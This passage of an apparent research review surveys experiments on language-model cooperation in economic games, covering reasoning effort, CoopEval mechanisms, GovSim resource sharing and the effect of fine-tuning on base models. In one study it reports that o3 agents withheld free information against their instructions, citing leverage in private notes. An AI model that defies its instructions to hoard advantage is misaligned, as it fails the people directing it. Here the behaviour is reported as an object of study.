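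The o3-mini results are an exception to the general pattern. Contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 as the effort setting increased, but they should have fallen if more reasoning always led to more defection. However, the high-effort result comes from a single run, as does the o1-preview result, and the setting may not change the amount of reasoning much. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that a similar setting had only a modest effect on reasoning length in other tasks.

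Contributing more didn't make the high-effort players richer. Without punishment, average contributions of 12.6 tokens should have earned each player about 47.5 tokens per round, but they earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed. Rewards only move tokens between players, so punishment must account for the loss. Each token spent on punishment removes four from the group, one from the punisher and three from the target. The 10.6-token shortfall therefore means players spent an average of two to three tokens each on punishment per round.

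The human participants in the experiment that inspired this design contributed 18.3 tokens, close to Llama's figure. They punished more often than they rewarded, while all of the models, with or without reasoning training, favored rewards.

### Does reasoning find the selfish answer?

In the proposed mechanism, the model first works out that defecting pays more whatever the others do, and then acts on this conclusion. But a model could work out the payoffs correctly and still contribute.

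Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to justify its choices and had GPT-4o sort the justifications into 15 types. They compared o1-mini, whose contributions declined, with the four non-reasoning models whose cooperation held up or grew. When justifying how much to contribute, o1-mini argued for benefiting from others' contributions without matching them in 28.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the cooperative models. It appealed to Nash equilibrium or similar ideas in 35.9% of cases, compared with 3.6% for the cooperative models. It argued for encouraging cooperation in 28.1% of cases, compared with 91.5% for the cooperative models.

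The two sides mentioned their own earnings about equally often. When choosing a group, both cited maximizing their payoff about 94% of the time. In one round, Llama argued that contributing all 20 tokens would raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a full group, the project alone would return fewer than 5 of those tokens to Llama, so this is a mistake unless rewards from other players make up the difference. In another example, o1-mini pointed out that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff in a group without sanctions. These examples suggest that the models had the same goal but calculated differently how to reach it.

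The justifications are evidence for the mechanism, but they may not reveal what determined the choices. The researchers grouped the models by how their contributions changed, so it is unsurprising that the defectors gave reasons for defecting. The researchers also saw only the explanation in o1-mini's answer, because OpenAI hides the model's full reasoning. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found that even a full chain of reasoning may not clearly mention the fact about another party that changed a model's behavior.

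All these models had to write reasons for their choices, which complicates the contrast with Li and Shirado's first experiment. The prompt for choosing a group also told them to "reason deeply". Llama still contributed almost everything, and GPT-4o always contributed more than 5 tokens. Requiring a written explanation therefore doesn't by itself eliminate cooperation, at least when players meet repeatedly and can reward each other.

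### One model, with and without written reasoning

Experiments that keep the model fixed can separate the effects of written reasoning from those of reasoning training. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), four open-weight models without reasoning training played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The paper measures the distance from Nash equilibrium, which in this game is twice the cooperation rate if both copies cooperate equally often. The table converts the distances to cooperation rates on that assumption.

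| Model | Action only | Step-by-step reasoning first | Private notes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 15% | 67% |

The three larger models always cooperated when they gave only an action and mostly defected when they reasoned first. Private notes had a weaker and much less consistent effect, and they made the smallest model more cooperative. The prompt included the statement that mutual defection was the equilibrium, which could have steered the reasoning, but removing it changed nothing in the researchers' check.

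A more serious limitation is that the full cooperation disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". In this experiment, reasoning may have overridden a reaction to a word rather than a general willingness to cooperate. Li and Shirado's options had neutral labels, so their results need another explanation.

What a model reasons about also affects how much it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, where the goal was long-term reward, cooperation often rose when models stopped writing out their reasoning. But it also rose when the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning, all from the public goods game. When Mistral could see 80 past rounds, fine-tuning raised its cooperation from 50% to nearly 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The researchers selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% ended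 in cooperation, so Mistral may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

Affonso compared three pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models and found no general drop in cooperation. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about as often as the non-thinking versions, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3. However, the non-thinking models also wrote visible text while deciding, so the contrast was weaker than it would be between a model that only gives an answer and one that reasons at length first. The games were also repeated, which gives a model that thinks ahead more reason to cooperate than a single round would.

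### Newer reasoning models

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of recent reasoning models with their predecessors. It compares Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, using prompts adapted from the instructions for an experiment with people. Each model played a scripted partner that was either generous or extortionate. The generous partner always rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections, while the extortionate partner cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. The researchers also varied the partner's reputation and showed the models pictures of its facial expressions.

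The reasoning models did not cooperate less overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56.7% of decisions, almost the same as Claude 3.5, and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 54.4%, compared with 42.9% for GPT-4o. Overall rates hide a difference between partners. On average, the three newer models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones.

De Melo and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generally rely more on the partner's strategy than the older models did. Their figures for individual models support this only for Google's. After allowing for the other factors, the partner's strategy accounted for about 32% of the variation in cooperation for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 86% for Gemini 3. The share stayed at about 95% for Claude and fell slightly for OpenAI's models, from 72% to 69%.

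The models also played a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner. The reasoning models cooperated every time. This result supports the proposed mechanism over a general shift toward selfishness, because choosing the best-paying action leads to cooperation in this game and defection in the other.

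*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also found that cooperation depended on circumstances, in this case in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. All the models it tested except GPT-4o defected nearly every time in the standard game. When the prompt reported how similar the other player was, most of them switched to full cooperation at similarity scores between 60% and 80%. A player who expects a near-copy to make the same choice does better by cooperating. With higher reasoning effort, the language models behaved more as the researchers' formal model predicted.

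Neither study fully isolates reasoning training. De Melo and colleagues point out that their newer models also differ in size, training data and safety training, and they asked only the newer models to explain every decision in the main experiment. When they reduced the newer models' reasoning, those models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training rather than from the reasoning a model writes before a choice.

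Models with similar skill can still act differently in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, when defection brings no retaliation. With a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, and Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation and otherwise took the partner's facial expressions into account.

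## Do capable models cooperate when cooperation pays?

Capable models mostly cooperate when it benefits them. When researchers told recent models to earn as many points as possible, the models defected in one-shot dilemmas but often cooperated when repetition, a mediator or a contract made cooperation profitable. They cooperated much less when their partners kept changing, and in one experiment some capable models withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves.

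A player can cooperate without expecting anything in return, as when it gives away points in a dictator game, or it can give up points now to earn more later. More capable models could cooperate less when they gain nothing from it and more when they do. Across the same models, cooperation could therefore fall with capability in one-shot games and rise in repeated games.

### When repetition makes cooperation profitable

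Suppose two players meet in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each round has a probability δ of being followed by another. The partner plays grim trigger, so a single defection ends its cooperation for good. A player who always cooperates earns 2 points in each of 1/(1 − δ) expected rounds. A player who defects earns 3 points now and 1 point in each later round, and the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if:

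2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Waiting to defect later doesn't help, because the same comparison applies in every round. In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1). With an 80% chance of another round, cooperating earns 10 points on average and defecting earns 7.

When the condition holds, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but always defecting is also an equilibrium, however likely the next round is. A selfish player therefore has to guess which kind of partner it faces. With an 80% chance of another round, grim trigger earns 10 points against another grim trigger player and 4 against a player who always defects. Always defecting earns 7 against grim trigger and 5 against another player who always defects. If these are the only two kinds of partner, grim trigger is the better choice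 when the chance of meeting a grim trigger player is above 25%.

People respond to the prospect of future rounds too. When Dal Bó (2004) had people play prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random, the chance of further rounds reduced defection, closely matching the theory's predictions.

### A parallel in people

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos reported in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019) that groups of people with higher scores on a reasoning test cooperate more in repeated dilemmas. According to their 2016 working-paper version, the researchers divided University of Warwick students into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them how the groups were chosen. Within each group, students played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. A lone defector earned 50 and a lone cooperator earned 12. Both players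 earned 48 if they cooperated and 25 if they defected.

When the chance of another round was 75%, both groups started at similar cooperation rates. The higher-scoring group eventually reached 80% to 90%, while the lower-scoring group stayed at about 40%. When the chance was 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Proto and colleagues conclude that high scorers do not cooperate unconditionally.

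The threshold for these payoffs is only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25), or 8%, so cooperation could have been an equilibrium in both conditions. But cooperating was riskier when another round was less likely. By the same reasoning as before, when the chance of another round is 75%, conditional cooperation beats constant defection if at least 16% of partners also cooperate conditionally. When the chance is 50%, the required share rises to 38%. The students may have been responding to how confident they had to be that their partners would cooperate.

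The groups differed most after rounds in which both players had cooperated. Lower-scoring players were more likely to defect next, which immediately gained them 2 points but risked the partner's later cooperation. After the partner defected, both groups nearly always defected, the higher-scoring group perhaps slightly more often. The frontier models in Affonso differed from the cheaper ones in much the same way. They cooperated more reliably after the partner cooperated and less often after it defected.

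In a follow-up study, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues gave players information about each other's intelligence. Cooperation fell because players with higher intelligence scores trusted lower-scoring partners less.

### Six models with a selfish goal

Tewolde and colleagues designed CoopEval to test whether language models cooperate when it serves their own interest. They told every model to maximize its own total points. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played three times, except in the games with changing partners. Each model assigned a probability to every available action, and the software used those probabilities to draw one.

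The four dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game in which both players chose simultaneously. To compare them, the researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the average rescaled payoff equals the cooperation rate.

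In one-shot play, the average was 0.07, because the recent models almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money about 80% of the time. Turning off Gemini's reasoning did not restore the cooperation that Li and Shirado found in older non-reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. Another possible reason is that the prompt gave the models a selfish goal.

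The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation profitable:

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players get new partners every round and see each partner's recent games. A fuller record also shows the earlier games of those partners' partners.
- Mediation: each model proposes a mediator, which is a public plan for playing on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. The models vote, and each then either delegates to the winning mediator or plays for itself.
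- Contracts: each model proposes payments between the players that depend on their actions. The models vote, and the winning contract takes effect only if every player accepts it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then never earns less than by defecting independently, and earns 2 points instead of 1 when the other player also delegates. A good contract might require anyone who defects against a cooperator to give the cooperator 2 points. A player would then earn 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player did.

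The table gives the rescaled average payoffs, calculated from the paper's results for each game.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simpler record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
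| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The rise from 0.10 to 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma is good evidence that these models cooperate to raise their own payoff. The goal stayed the same, and the models' written reasoning mostly cited their own payoff and strategic equilibrium. Before the researchers added any mechanism, almost no answers mentioned trust or the group's welfare.

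### Why some mechanisms worked better

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller reputation record, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation among selfish players, but the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. One likely reason is that the mechanisms require different amounts of trust. Under repetition, a model has to expect its partner to return cooperation. A good contract makes cooperation the best choice even against a defector, so a model only has to compare payoffs. The high score for contracts is therefore mainly evidence that models are good at writing and understanding them.

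Cooperation based on reputation requires trust in a whole population. If a model defects to punish a defector, its next partner sees a defection, and only the fuller record shows that it may have been justified. But models cooperated less when they had the fuller record, perhaps because they handled the longer history poorly. In the reputation games, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in 58% of the models' explanations.

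Models also responded much more to whether the game might continue than to how long it was likely to last. Tewolde and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with a 70%, 80% or 90% chance of another round. Cooperation rates were 86%, 77% and 84%, respectively, with later rounds weighted by their probability. All three settings are above the 50% threshold at which cooperation can pay, but cooperating is riskier at 70% than at 90%. For it to pay, the chance that the other player uses grim trigger must be at least 43% at the 70% setting and at least 11% at the 90% setting. A selfish player should therefore cooperate more readily at 90%, but the models did not. A test below 50% would be more informative, because a model that still cooperated there could not be following the incentives.

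The researchers also simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common. With no mechanism, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as cooperative models such as GPT-4o died out. With repetition, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation and contracts, it rose to about 1. Selecting models for their own payoffs therefore favored cooperation when cooperating raised those payoffs. The simulation only changed how common each model was, so it doesn't show that any model learned to cooperate.

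### Why GPT-4o did worst

The next table gives the average payoff for each model. Under contracts, a model can score above 1 because it can receive payments from others.

| Model | None | Repetition | Reputation, fuller record | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
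| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's negative score in one-shot play came from cooperating with models that defected. However, it may not have cooperated out of generosity. In some of its explanations, GPT-4o correctly identified the action that always gave the higher payoff, but still assigned some probability to other actions to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability is useful in games like rock-paper-scissors, but here it only lowered GPT-4o's payoff. A model that cooperates half the time for this reason is making a mistake, so a newer model that stops doing this has become better at the game, not less generous.

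The same habit hurt GPT-4o most under mediation. It often failed to delegate even when it recognized delegating as the best choice, and when one player doesn't delegate, a typical mediator defects on behalf of the others. In the public goods and traveler's dilemma games, the mediators GPT-4o proposed also often failed to make cooperation stable. Qwen3-30B, the cheapest model, had trouble delegating consistently too. With the fuller reputation record, however, GPT-4o earned more than either version of Gemini.

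The two versions of Gemini scored about the same under most mechanisms, so a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to find profitable cooperation. Claude's low score under contracts comes mostly from the public goods game, where the estimate is very uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in that setting.

### Smaller models and a shared lake

Profitable cooperation takes some foresight, which many models lacked in 2024. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every copy privately decided how much to catch, and then the group talked. The remaining fish doubled, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remained, the stock collapsed for good. Two other scenarios used the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted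 river.

If each copy catches 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so each copy catches 120 tons over 12 months. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, that is all it ever catches. A single copy can still gain by taking more while the others hold back, which makes this a social dilemma, but even a selfish player has reason to preserve the fish stock.

The researchers wrote the instructions to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes each agent's goals as maximizing its own consumption and surviving, which are in tension with the group's goal of sustainability. The table gives the share of 15 runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months.

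| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% |
| Qwen 110B | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and 8B, Qwen 72B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B | 0% |

The most capable models did best, although the top three were only one run apart. Size alone was not enough, since Llama 3 70B exhausted every resource in the first month, as did the 8B version.

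The failures look more like poor foresight than greed. Piatti and colleagues gave the models separate test questions, including how much to harvest when choosing alone. Scores on that question explained 92% of the variation in how long the resources lasted. They also added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the largest sustainable harvest and warning that the resource would shrink if everyone exceeded it. The resources then lasted four months longer on average. The sentence helped the agents with the calculation, but it also gave them a common number to agree on and may have worked as a moral cue.

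Among the four most successful models, agents overused the resource by about 22% more when they couldn't communicate. When a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%.

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim's fishing scenario with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to study relationships between agents rather than the effect of capability.

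### Withholding free help

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested cooperation in groups of ten agents, all copies of the same model. Each agent held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. In each of 20 rounds, agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept the piece. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and to maximize the whole system's revenue. If capable models cooperate whenever they have a reason to, they should have no trouble doing so here.

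Withholding information earns a player nothing in this game, so it isn't a social dilemma. A simple program finished 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting tasks immediately. The models finished between 6% and 79% as many.

A group can perform poorly because its members won't share or because they fail to request what they need and submit their work. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one half of the exchange at a time. When software sent all the requests, the models only had to answer them and submit tasks, so a poor result suggested unwillingness to share. When software answered all the requests, a poor result suggested inability to make requests or submit tasks. The table shows the tasks finished as a percentage of the program's 204.

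| Model | No automation | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The evidence of uncooperative behavior is strongest for o3. It could do the work, since it reached 95% when the software shared the information, but only 15% when sharing was up to the model. The researchers also searched the agents' private notes from each round. About 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

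The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when the software took over the requests, and unwillingness to share should not alone cause such a drop. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed it. It still answered 77% of them, but submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information. Only 0.1% of its notes contained language about withholding or leverage. GPT-5 mini's output also fell with automatic requests, by half, so part of its failure may have the same cause.

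The evidence also does not establish the title's suggestion that more capable models cooperate less. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' output and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers (r = 0.16). With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. OpenAI's o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

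Even so, o3's behavior is hard to explain as simple self-interest. A selfish player would be indifferent to sending information, since it loses nothing by doing so, and might send it to get help in return. A player following the instructions would always send it. Because they withheld information, ten copies of o3 finished about 34 tasks in total instead of a possible 204, so each copy also did worse individually. In one note, an agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." This reasoning was mistaken, because agents always kept a copy of whatever they sent. The agents seem to have bargained out of habit, even though there was nothing to bargain over.

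Incentives still mattered. Paying the sender a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece it shared nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks. Spelling out the best procedure, including sending whatever others requested, raised it only to 63. This is consistent with o3 giving its own earnings more weight than its instructions call for, but the bonus may also have counted as revenue for the group. GPT-5 mini completed more tasks with the procedure (157) than with the bonus (137), which suggests that it needed clearer instructions more than a reward.

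## What does fine-tuning change in the play of a base model?

Fine-tuning usually makes a model's play depend more on the payoffs and on what the other players have done. In a comparison of seven model families, it also lowered average cooperation, but in the public goods game the whole drop came from three models whose base versions had cooperated almost all the time. Training models on the games themselves produces steady defection or steady cooperation, depending on what the training rewards.

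### Why compare a model with its own base?

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same size, network design and original training text, so any difference in their play must come from post-training. Comparing them can't show which part of post-training caused the difference, because post-training usually mixes many kinds of examples and rewards. The comparison also requires a way to get the base model to play.

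Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared the next-word probabilities of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B in a prisoner's dilemma. They prompted the model to maximize its own payoff. Of the total probability given to the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", "Cooperate" received nearly all in the base version and about 39% in the instruction-tuned version.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked at how the preference formed. A language model processes text in layers, and researchers can convert the state of each layer into a provisional next-word prediction. In both versions, the probability of "Cooperate" rose in the later layers, peaking at about 99% in the base model and 95% in the tuned one. Only the tuned model's last layer lowered it. They conclude that instruction tuning restrains a cooperative tendency that was already there.

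The tendency may be toward a word rather than an action. The tuned model's late swing disappeared when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", but the base model was tested only with those two words. The measure also excludes everything else the model might have written. If a base model assigns both words a low probability, the ratio between them is weak evidence of how it would play.

The other solution is to let the base model write its answer. In *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), base models gave a reason and then picked one of the listed options, as the fine-tuned versions did. This produces actual play over many rounds, but a base model may pick an option because it is listed first or because its label already appears many times in the prompt.

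### How a reward shifts the odds

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually combines a reward for good answers with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty helps keep the text fluent and discourages strange ways of earning reward.

Suppose a model cooperates with probability p₀ before training and p afterwards, and cooperating earns r more reward than defecting. Training then looks for the p that maximizes:

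p × r − β × [p × ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The expression in square brackets measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with the guilt weight in Fehr and Schmidt's formula.) Setting the derivative to zero gives:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + r/β

The reward therefore multiplies the odds of cooperating by exp(r/β). For any number of possible answers, the same result is:

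new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

For example, if a base model cooperates 55% of the time, its odds of cooperating are 1.22 to 1. Suppose cooperating earns 0.5 more reward than defecting. With β at 0.5, fine-tuning multiplies the odds by exp(1), or 2.7, and the cooperation rate rises to 77%. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by exp(5), or 148, and the rate rises to 99%. If defecting earns 0.5 more instead, the cooperation rate falls to 31% with β at 0.5 and to 1% with β at 0.1.

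The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how often the base model already cooperates. A moderate reward can turn a near-even split into a clear preference, but it barely changes a model that almost never cooperates. A base model that cooperates 1% of the time would reach only about 3% with the weaker push, and 60% with the stronger one.

DPO is designed to reach the same solution, but the formula doesn't apply to SFT, which has no reward. In ordinary post-training, nobody sets r for a prisoner's dilemma. It is the difference between the scores that raters or the reward model happen to give a cooperative answer and a self-interested one, so theory alone can't predict whether training will make the model more or less cooperative.

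### Seven families at three stages

Liu and colleagues followed seven families of open-weight models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, through three stages: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version they call "aligned", which had further training. That further training was DPO in four families, RLHF in two, and reinforcement learning on mathematics in DeepSeekMath.

Copies of each model played each other in seven games for 200 rounds. They saw either the last 2 or the last 40 rounds. Liu and colleagues told the models in the prompt that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should aim for long-run points. They also varied the payoffs, making 84 versions of the games in total.

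Four of the games were versions of the public goods game, the sharing of a common resource, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. The other three work as follows:

- In the donation game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, a player can pay a cost to give a benefit to each of the other two. In one version, paying 0.6 points gives each of them 0.6.
- In the volunteer's dilemma, all three players receive a benefit if at least one of them pays for it.
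- In the assurance game, a player can take a safe 3 points or join a project. Joining pays between 3.15 and 4.2 points if enough others join, and nothing if they don't.

The table gives average cooperation with 40 rounds visible. Each range covers four settings of the game's main payoff.

| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 57–60% | 34–43% | 31–42% |
| Common resource | 62–68% | 27–33% | 20–26% |
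| Donation game | 53–54% | 13–16% | 9–12% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 70–81% | 42–52% | 34–46% |
| Assurance game | 86–87% | 72–81% | 70–85% |
| Traveler's dilemma: average claim, from 0 to 100 | 38–41 | 67 | 60–63 |

The fine-tuned versions cooperated less than the base versions in every game with a yes-or-no choice, including the trust game. The gap was largest in the donation game. The fine-tuned groups also earned fewer points on average in the public goods and donation games, because each contribution in those games raises the group's total.

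In the traveler's dilemma, by contrast, the fine-tuned models claimed more, which is the more cooperative choice because both players do better if both claim a lot. In the volunteer's dilemma, a lower rate of volunteering isn't necessarily bad for the group, since one volunteer is enough and any others pay without adding any benefit.

Fine-tuned models also responded more to payoffs. When the return on each contributed point fell from 0.8 to 0.4, public goods contributions dropped by about 3 percentage points in the base models and by about 10 in the fine-tuned ones. In the assurance game, base models joined equally often whether success paid 5% or 40% more than the safe option. The SFT versions joined about 8 percentage points less often at 5% than at 40%, and the aligned versions 12 points less often.

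### Is a base model's play cooperation?

Choosing at random could explain why the base models' average in the donation game stays near 54% whatever the payoffs, but not why their average in the assurance game is 87%. The results for individual model families, averaged here over the payoff settings, explain both figures.

| Family | Donation: base | Assurance: base | Public goods: base | Public goods: SFT | Public goods: aligned |
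|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 96% | 99% | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 89% | 99% | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | 48% | 73% | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| InternLM2 7B | 42% | 41% | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2% | 96% | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B (Nemotron-Cascade) | 1% | 100% | 16% | 53% | 41% |

The base models donated 54% of the time on average in the donation game, but only Mistral's and InternLM2's were close to that rate. Three others nearly always donated, and two almost never did.

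The base versions of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama 3.1 cooperated at least 75% of the time in each of the five yes-or-no games in this table and the previous one, at every payoff setting. Generosity is a doubtful explanation, because SmolLM2's average claim in the traveler's dilemma was about 4 on the scale of 100, close to the least cooperative choice. A model that always picked the first option would play this way if the prompts listed the cooperative action and the lowest claim first. Repetition may also contribute, since a model that continues text is likely to repeat a label that appears in every earlier round.

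InternLM2's base model came closest to choosing at random. It cooperated between 35% and 46% of the time in all five games, whether cooperating was a pure sacrifice or the best reply to a cooperative group. Mistral's base model stayed near 50% in three of the games.

The base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 did respond to the rules. They almost never donated in the donation game, where donating always lowered their own payoff, and almost always joined the assurance project, where joining raised their payoff as long as the others joined too. OLMo's volunteering fell from 83% to 30% as the cost rose from an eighth of the benefit to seven eighths. These two models account for about 28 points of the 33-point gap between the average donation and assurance rates. Evidently, a base model can learn to follow incentives before any post-training. Recent base models may do so more often, since these two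 are the newest of the seven.

The average drop in public goods contributions after fine-tuning comes from the three families whose base models nearly always contributed. Their contribution rate fell from 99% to 37% after SFT and 23% after further training. In the other four families, the rate rose on average from 28% to 38% after SFT and 47% after further training.

The donation game provides stronger evidence of a real decline. In those four families, the average fell from 23% to 16% to 13%, although OLMo and Qwen3 started near zero. Fine-tuned models seem less willing to give when the whole benefit goes to others.

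The effect of fine-tuning also differs between model families. After further training, DeepSeekMath went from 36% to 4% in the public goods game, while Zephyr went from 54% to 89%. Liu and colleagues calculate that differences between families account for 91% of the variation in the effect of supervised fine-tuning on public goods play, and that differences in payoffs account for the rest.

### A longer history

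In the six games with a yes-or-no choice, showing the models 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after further training. *The Memory Curse* had found such declines in fine-tuned models, and the new result suggests that most of the effect appears with SFT. The additional decline after further training is too small and variable to be certain.

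We can learn little from SmolLM2's base model, whose cooperation rate didn't change at all, because a model that always gives the same answer can't react to a longer history. OLMo and Qwen3 provide a better test because their base models responded to the payoffs. With the longer history, cooperation rose by 2 points in OLMo's base version but fell by 14 in the SFT version and by 9 in the DPO version. The declines in the Qwen3 family were 6, 11 and 20 points. InternLM2 is the exception, with a larger decline in the base model than in either fine-tuned version.

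Liu and colleagues suggest that the copies may be keeping one another in mutual defection. To hold the partners' behavior constant, they took saved public goods games and asked the fine-tuned models for one new decision, with the record of past play either visible or hidden. SFT models contributed 42% of the time with the record visible and 58% with it hidden, compared with 41% and 63% for the aligned models. Showing the record therefore reduced contributions even when no further rounds followed, though hiding it also shortened the prompts.

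### Single decisions and last rounds

Further training after SFT looks more favorable to cooperation in one-shot play than in repeated play. In single public goods decisions, the aligned models contributed 9 percentage points more often than the SFT models. After 200 rounds with 40 visible, their average was 1 point lower. The lead also reversed in the common resource game and the volunteer's dilemma, from +3 to −7 points in both. The change was consistent only in the volunteer's dilemma, where the difference moved in the same direction in all seven model families. In the public goods game, the families varied so much that the average reversal could be chance.

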